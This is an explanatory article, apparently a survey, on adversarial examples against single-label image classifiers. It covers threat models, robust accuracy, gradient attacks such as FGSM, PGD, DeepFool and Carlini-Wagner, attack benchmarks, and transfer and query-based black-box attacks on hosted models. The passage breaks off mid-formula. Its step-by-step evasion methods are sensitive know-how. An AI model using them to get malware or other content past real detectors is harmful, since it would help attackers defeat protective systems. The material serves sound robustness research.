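# Adversarial examples against single-label classifiers: attacks, defences, and what is known for multi-label classifiers

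## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker is assumed to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives a typical case. A network called VGG-19 classifies a photograph as a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after a change too small for people to see.

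Researchers study such inputs for several reasons. Some want to protect a working system, such as a malware detector, from people who gain by evading it. Others use attacks to test a system because random testing seldom finds rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. Still others want to know how far machine vision differs from human vision, since a person who looks at the altered robin still sees a robin.

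Nearly all work on adversarial examples uses single-label classifiers, which assign each input exactly one of several classes (many papers call them multi-class). A multi-label classifier assigns a set of labels, so it can label one photograph "beach", "dog" and "child" at once. The standard definition of an adversarial example was developed around the single-label case.

### From an image to one answer

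A computer stores a colour image as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers usually divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, the standard small test set, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the standard large test set, holds over a million photographs at much higher resolution, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. Older papers also use MNIST, a set of 784-pixel grey images of handwritten digits.

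A neural network maps this list to one score per class. The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the score of class i, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Take just three classes, cat, dog and frog, with scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The answer is "cat". Since the probabilities always sum to one, no class can gain unless another loses, and some class comes out on top whatever the image shows.

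The loss measures how wrong the output is. Single-label classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss here is −ln 0.66, or 0.42. Suppose a small change to the image moves the scores to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1. The probability of "cat" drops to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91, and the answer becomes "dog".

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For a CIFAR-10 image, these 3,072 numbers give the direction in which a small step raises the loss fastest, and the best-known attack algorithms follow that direction.

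### The formal definition and the size of a change

Let C(x) be the class that the classifier outputs for the input x, and y the correct class. The input x + δ is an adversarial example if

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, a list of numbers as long as the image, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The values of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be an image. Many papers also require that the classifier was right about x, but Carlini and colleagues note that some count any x + δ as adversarial if its predicted class differs from that of x.

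The formula does not require y to remain the correct label after the change. Researchers assume that a change within the budget is too small to alter the correct label.

Researchers commonly use four norms to measure the size of the attacker's change, δ. If an image has only four pixel values, and the attacker raises the first by 3 levels and lowers the third by 4, then δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this δ |
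|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 4 |

The choice of norm affects how the altered picture looks. Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that attacks under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit usually change all pixels a little and produce a faint blur, while attacks under an ℓ1 limit change a few pixels a lot, and these look like grains of salt and pepper.

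For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A pixel value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once. If every value moves by the full 8 levels, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is large even though each shift is too small to notice.

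### From spam filters to deep networks

The problem is older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and co-workers, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of an email could get it past a linear spam filter, which adds up one weight per word. Spammers misspelt words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate email. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey covering twenty years, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) still felt the need to correct the belief that the field began in 2014.

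Adversarial examples are used in evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model without changing its training data or weights. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns a fault, such as a backdoor that a particular input pattern later triggers.

For some years researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist attack. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector. But as Biggio and Roli point out, that strategy suited linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack for non-linear classifiers that follows the gradient of the detector's score. The detectors in the paper counted keywords in the structure of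 a PDF file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing an object can corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time. An attacker who knew only the type of classifier, and trained a copy on 100 samples, did nearly as well.

The small neural networks in that experiment were harder to evade because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow. This is not good evidence that they were secure, because the attack worked much better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files.

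Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible change to the object or its background. For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network output l for x + r. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for class l, and searched over the weight until the output was l.

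Szegedy et al. (2013) found a close adversarial example for every image they tried on digit classifiers, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a network trained on YouTube frames. In one figure, AlexNet classifies several quite different altered pictures as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness levels.

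Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes of about the same size. One of their digit networks got 2% of clean test images wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised that to 2.2%, while adversarial changes of about that size raised it to 100%. Even noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits left accuracy at 51%, so the damage comes from the direction of the change. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks. They caused 26.2% error on a network with a different architecture trained on the same images, compared with 2.6% under random noise, and 5.9% error on a network trained on different images, compared with 2.4%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described adversarial changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", a phrase that stuck.

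### The threat model

The worst case depends on what the attacker can do, so researchers state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, no experiment could refute a claim of robustness. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, defeating it under a different norm is informative but does not refute that claim.

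In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, C(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker, C(x + δ) = y\*. For a picture of a cat, an untargeted attack could produce any other label, while a targeted attack might have to produce "dog". In malware detection, the only error that matters is classifying malicious software as harmless. The terms can differ in older papers. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples and call an attack that aims for a chosen wrong answer "error-specific". They also object to the idea that an adversarial example should be as small a change as possible. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the change because they were studying how sensitive networks are, but someone attacking a real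 system would make the largest change allowed so that the classifier is as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries, or has only a similar model to work with. Cases in between are called grey-box. The white-box assumption is the most common, although few real attackers have the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because it allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of a defence. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about its design is public.

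A defender may still keep a secret that works like a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues say such a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model. New random numbers drawn for each prediction meet both conditions. An attacker can recover a fixed vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so such a vector does not qualify.

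For images, the permitted change is normally defined by a norm and a bound ε, together with the assumption that the attacker can set pixel values directly. Other domains need other rules, such as the rule for PDF files that the attacker may only add content.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is defined only for a given norm and ε, as the share of test inputs for which C(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is allowed, and it cannot rise as ε grows.

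Researchers can't try every permitted change to an image, because even in whole brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 options for each of its 3,072 values. Instead, they run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is at most 55%, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 550. Papers about attacks often report the attack success rate instead, which here is 400 out of 950, or 42%.

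Robust accuracy is well below clean accuracy, even on small images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, a record at the time.

### Cases that strain the definition

The formula swaps a question about meaning, whether the right answer is still the same, for a question about distance. Sometimes the swap fails.

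A small change to an input can alter its true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. A classifier that still outputs "3" is wrong, but it is robust by the formula because its output did not change. To describe such cases, they introduce a labelling oracle, O(x), the label that people would give x. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any input that an attacker constructs so that C(x) ≠ O(x).

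They also measured how often this happens. Starting from 100 digits, they made changes within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 and showed the results to people, counting a label as changed when 70% agreed on a new one. An automated method changed the label in 37% of cases, and changes made by hand did so in 88%. They then tested a model proven to predict the test label for 87% of test images under any change within that budget. It agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, because the guarantee, though sound, covered a budget too large for the task.

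The problem is smaller at a budget of 8 brightness levels than at 0.4, which is 102 levels, but it remains. From a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked within the 8-level budget no longer fit their original label. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy at that budget would have to disagree with people about those images.

People can notice a change without being misled by it. Stickers on a stop sign are plain to see, but no driver takes the sign for anything else. If a classifier does, the sign is an adversarial example in any ordinary sense, even though the change far exceeds a small ℓ∞ budget. Shifting most pictures by a single pixel also far exceeds that budget, though hardly anyone would notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system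 whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter because viewers don't mind, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under the looser changes available to real attackers. This argument justifies the norm budget as a minimum requirement, though it gives no reason to trust a classifier that meets the requirement against an attacker who can make other kinds of changes, such as putting tape on an object.

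Finally, an input may not resemble anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images that people cannot recognise but that networks classified as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Some looked like television static, including one that a network classified as a lion. The formula does not cover these images because they have no original x and no correct y. The oracle of Tramèr and colleagues puts them in a separate "garbage class". A single-label classifier without such a class has to choose one of its existing classes, but softmax does not force it to be nearly certain, since it could give every class equal probability.

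## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker with a network's weights can compute how the loss responds to every pixel value and choose the change accordingly. Attacks of this kind solve one of two optimisation problems, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, call fixed-budget and minimum-norm. A fixed-budget attack raises the loss as far as it can within ε:

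maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y.

In both problems x + δ must remain a valid image.

A fixed-budget attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at one budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image, and the sizes of these changes give an upper bound at every budget. If the smallest changes found for three images are 2, 5 and 9 brightness levels, robust accuracy is at most 67% at a budget of 4 levels and at most 33% at 8.

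### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues made the fixed-budget problem easy by treating the loss as linear close to the image. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x, with one entry for each of the n pixel values. For a small change,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker can only influence the sum. Under an ℓ∞ limit each δᵢ may take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

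δ = ε · sign(g).

The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. A pixel value that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best change would instead point in the direction of g.

A linear classifier shows how much such a step can change a score. Suppose it separates cats from dogs by the score Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, positive for cats, with 3,072 inputs and weights whose mean absolute value is 0.01. To push a cat image towards "dog", the attacker lowers each pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel value moves by only about 3% of its range and lowers the score by an average of 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.000314, but the 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96. That would remove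 nearly all of the 1.0 lead that "cat" had over "dog" in the three-class example of the previous section.

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the shifts would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical total would be √3072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than when all the shifts have the same sign. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist.

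FGSM finds the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ budget when the classifier is linear. On a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are only roughly linear, but the method still worked on many of them. At the same ε, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

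FGSM can fail when the loss curves within the budget, because the gradient at x no longer describes the loss once the image has moved by ε. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that, on some datasets, FGSM failed on some images even with a very large ε.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and co-workers had already tried this when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave projected gradient descent (PGD) the form that researchers now treat as standard. (The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss.) For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

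1. Start at a random point in the permitted region, by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region: set any value that has left the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, or from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
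5. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run finds an adversarial example.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))).

If a pixel has a value of 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2, the permitted range is 112 to 128. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient is positive, the value moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have become negative, in which case the next step lowers it to 126. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 120 to 112 or 128 in its only step.

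PGD's extra steps matter most on networks that already resist weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and attacked it at a budget of 8 levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

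On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, they varied the restarts as well:

| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Accuracy was still falling at the strongest setting, so 89.3% is probably not the true robust accuracy.

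Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no cleverer gradient attack would do much better than PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conceded that rare points of much higher loss might exist, but argued that no method relying on gradients would easily find them. The evidence is good for the networks they tried, whose gradients were informative. But even on those networks, two runs can end at nearly the same loss on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so that one succeeds and the other fails. This may be why using twenty starts instead of one lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points at 40 steps.

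### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked on the minimum-norm problem, again by way of the linear case. If a classifier outputs the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the other class runs at right angles to the boundary, and the smallest change has an exact formula:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

Its ℓ2 length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For example, if w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, the change is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and brings f to zero.

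A network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces f with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to where that approximation is zero, and repeats until the predicted label changes. It then increases the total perturbation by 2%, because the iterations tend to stop on the boundary rather than beyond it.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class and moves the input towards the closest. The estimate is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the gradient of that gap. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0 and "frog" by 1.9, and the gradients of these gaps have lengths 0.5 and 2.0. The estimated distances are 2.0 for "dog" and 0.95 for "frog", so the attack moves the input towards "frog" even though "dog" has the higher score.

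On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool changed images by an average of 2.3% of their ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, the attack of Szegedy and colleagues over 50, and FGSM 0.18. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and the experiment used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them.

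DeepFool is greedy and stops at the first crossing of the decision boundary it reaches, which may not be the nearest, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a refinement, FAB, that pulls each new point part of the way back towards the original image. FAB can also restart from random points half as far from the original as the best adversarial example so far. In a test on MNIST, a version without the pull, in effect an improved DeepFool, did worse than FAB with the same number of restarts.

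### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum of distance and loss that Szegedy and colleagues had minimised, but replaced the cross-entropy loss, the way of keeping pixel values in range, and the optimiser. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

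Z stands for the logits, and f is a margin loss that measures how far the target class trails the highest-scoring other class. If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the target is "dog", f is 1.0. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, the difference is −0.2, and with κ = 0, f is 0. Once the target leads, f therefore stops affecting the optimisation, and the term ‖δ‖² moves the image back towards the original until the lead is almost gone. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ. The loss assumes a single winning class, so it has to be redefined for multi-label classifiers.

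To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner do not clip them. Clipping after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel value stuck far out of range, where its gradient is zero. Instead they write

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image.

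If the constant c is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If it is too large, the attack takes the easiest route across the boundary, and distance has little influence. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works. When comparing loss functions, they used 20 search steps with 10,000 iterations of the Adam optimiser in each, although Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000.

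That comparison covered seven loss functions on MNIST. Attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, though for a random target their changes were about 25% larger than those made with the margin loss (4.35 against 3.47). Three of the losses computed from softmax probabilities often failed, and against the hardest target they succeeded on only 17% to 24% of images. These figures suggest that cross-entropy was not the worst loss, although Carlini and Wagner say it was.

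Carlini and Wagner's attack found much smaller changes than DeepFool, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap comes from trying all nine wrong classes and keeping the best result, and they used their own implementation of DeepFool. Because the changes are so small, rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels can undo the attack. When it did, they repaired the example by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

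Carlini and Wagner needed a different method for the ℓ∞ norm because its gradient acts only on the largest entry of δ. While the optimiser shrinks that entry, another grows, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Their attack therefore penalises every entry above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all entries fit below it. On ImageNet, it could produce any chosen label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Repeated sign steps remained competitive, and for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 they needed a smaller change (0.0078) than the new attack (0.0092). A single sign step was ineffective for targeted attacks, reaching a randomly chosen ImageNet class for only 2% of images, compared with 99% for repeated steps.

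### Vanishing gradients and automatic step sizes

Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient nearly vanishes when the correct class's logit is far above the others. Its derivative with respect to that logit is p − 1, where p is the correct class's probability, and its derivative with respect to any other logit is that class's own probability. For the cat picture, with probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the derivatives are −0.34, 0.24 and 0.10. If the logit for "cat" were 20 above the next highest instead of 1, the probability of each other class would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹ or less, and all three derivatives would be close to zero. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of these derivatives, so it shrinks with them.

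Shrinking the gradient doesn't by itself stop FGSM or PGD, which use only the gradient's sign, but rounding it to zero does. When the largest logit leads the others by 110, the other probabilities fall to about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The computer stores them as zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Defensive distillation is a training method that made the logits about eighty times larger, and Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of earlier attacks on it partly to such rounding. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted class, so a network can stop these attacks without being any more robust.

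A margin loss avoids the problem because it skips the softmax. Its derivatives are 1 for the strongest wrong class and −1 for the correct class, however large the lead. The loss still grows with the logits, and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) corrects for this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture the ratio is 1.0 / 1.9, or 0.53, and it stays at 0.53 if every logit is a hundred times larger. Where gradients don't vanish, changing the loss may not strengthen the attack. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps of PGD with a margin loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%, while 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced it to 45.8%.

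PGD's other weakness is its fixed step size. If the step is too long, pixel values jump back and forth across the permitted range; if it is too short, the attack makes too little progress before it runs out of steps. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with long steps and checks its progress at set points. If the loss is no longer rising fast enough, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far, so the user chooses little besides the number of steps. APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR are two of the four attacks in the AutoAttack test suite.

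The attacks differ enormously in cost. The table counts forward and backward passes through the network for one image.

| Attack | What it optimises | Passes per image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | loss within an ℓ∞ budget | 2 | the loss curves within the budget; seldom reaches a chosen class |
| PGD | loss within a budget | 2 per step: 40 for 20 steps, 4,000 for 100 steps and 20 starts | badly chosen step size; zero gradients |
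| APGD | loss within a budget | about 2 per step | zero gradients, if run with cross-entropy alone |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 distance to the nearest boundary | about 11 per iteration with ten classes | stops at the first crossing; cannot aim for a chosen class |
| Carlini and Wagner | distance plus c times the margin loss | up to 400,000 for 20 values of c | too slow for large tests; poor results if c is wrong |

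### How the attacks compare today

Cinà and colleagues argue that the comparisons in papers proposing new attacks, which nearly always favour the new attack, mean little because each paper uses its own networks, settings and computing budget. Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can still use different amounts of computation, since some need two passes per iteration and others add restarts or internal searches. Their benchmark, AttackBench, gives every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes. It wraps the network in code that counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Many existing implementations return the last one, which may be worse.

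Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack gave clearly different results, so whether a network withstands PGD in a test may depend as much on the software library as on the network.

One benchmark scores each attack by its "optimality", which compares the distances it finds with the smallest distances found by any attack in the test. Suppose the smallest known changes for two images have sizes 2 and 4, and an attack finds changes of sizes 3 and 4. If we plot robust accuracy against ε up to 4, where the best curve reaches zero, the area is 3 under the best curve and 3.5 under this attack's curve. An attack that found nothing would leave an area of 4. The score is (4 − 3.5) / (4 − 3), or 0.5, because the attack reduced the area by half as much as the best known results did. Very few attacks outperformed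 all the others on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. A score of 1 means only that an attack matched the best results in the test, and the true smallest changes may be smaller still.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the same score to work out which attacks are worth running together. Their pool consists of newer minimum-norm methods that avoid the slow outer search over c, and it excludes DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) adjusts the budget within a single run, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it after a failure. APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues devised, applies the same idea to APGD. ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD instead adjust the weight between loss and distance during the run. For the ℓ0 norm, σ-zero replaces the count of changed pixel values, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation. Each run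 of these attacks took at most 1,000 passes.

A greedy algorithm run on 17 robust networks then divided 12,000 passes per image among the attacks. At each step, it added passes where they raised the score most per pass. The totals below include restarts and runs aimed at particular classes.

| Norm | Passes given to each attack |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
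| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGDmin 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

No attack has the highest total under every norm. Under the three norms where APGDmin was a candidate, the algorithm gave it passes with both cross-entropy and DLR, so neither loss makes the other redundant. The totals don't rank the attacks by strength, because the algorithm gives an attack passes only for what it adds to those already chosen. A strong attack that succeeds on the same images as another may get none.

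Scionis and colleagues measured the effect of the extra computation on 13 other networks. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised the average score from 97.83% to 98.94% under ℓ1, but only from 99.29% to 99.57% under ℓ∞, where researchers have done most of their tuning. Gradient attacks under ℓ∞ therefore seem close to the best that this pool can do. But every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so all of them can fail together if a defence makes the gradients useless. The smallest known distances would then be too large, but this would not affect the scores.

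## Attacks without access to the model, and attacks on physical objects

The attacks in the previous section need the network's weights. An attacker without them can craft adversarial examples on a similar model, which may also fool the real one, or can query the real model and observe its outputs. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) divide query attacks by what the model returns. Score-based attacks use the probability of every class, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label.

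### Transfer from a substitute model

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, as Szegedy and colleagues had noticed with their altered digits. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this property, transferability, into an attack on models that they could only query for labels:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
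2. Ask the target model to label them, and train a substitute network on its answers.
3. For each image, compute how the substitute's score for the assigned label responds to every pixel value, and create a new image by moving each value by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Have the target label the new images, retrain the substitute, and repeat. Each round doubles the number of images.
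5. Run a white-box attack such as FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

Step 3 produces images in directions where the answer changes, which helps the substitute copy the target's decision boundary. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

The main target was MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers automatically on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. They then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 labelled images in six rounds. The resulting substitute classified only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly, yet MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it at ε = 0.3. Starting from 150 MNIST test images instead raised the misclassification rate to 84.24%. With logistic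 regression as the substitute, the rate was 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016).

These rates are weak evidence about typical commercial image classifiers, because the services trained their models on small datasets that the experimenters supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google trains a product like Google Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data, and that the attacker knows neither the data nor the training method.

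The allowed change was also large, since ε = 0.3 lets each pixel shift by more than 76 of the 255 brightness levels. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier they had trained themselves, 85.22% of adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25. On traffic signs at ε = 0.3, the substitutes misclassified over 98.98% of the altered images, while the target misclassified between 64% and 69%.

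A substitute doesn't have to be accurate. One traffic-sign substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%. The substitute's architecture seems to matter more. On the digits, nine architectures gave transfer rates from 43% to 76% at ε = 0.4, and the highest rate came from a copy of the target's architecture. Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited, but a difference of 33 percentage points would surely matter to an attacker.

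*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in realistic settings where attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. The paper adds that many vision systems start from a publicly available network trained on ImageNet, so an attacker can often guess part of the design.

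It is less clear why adversarial examples transfer between models. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's, perhaps because both models rely on the same useful but fragile patterns in the data.

### Attacks that see the scores

An attacker who sees probabilities can estimate the gradient without a substitute. To find out how the loss responds to pixel value i, they query the model with that value raised by a small amount h and again with it lowered by h:

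gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ, y) − L(x − h·eᵢ, y)) / 2h,

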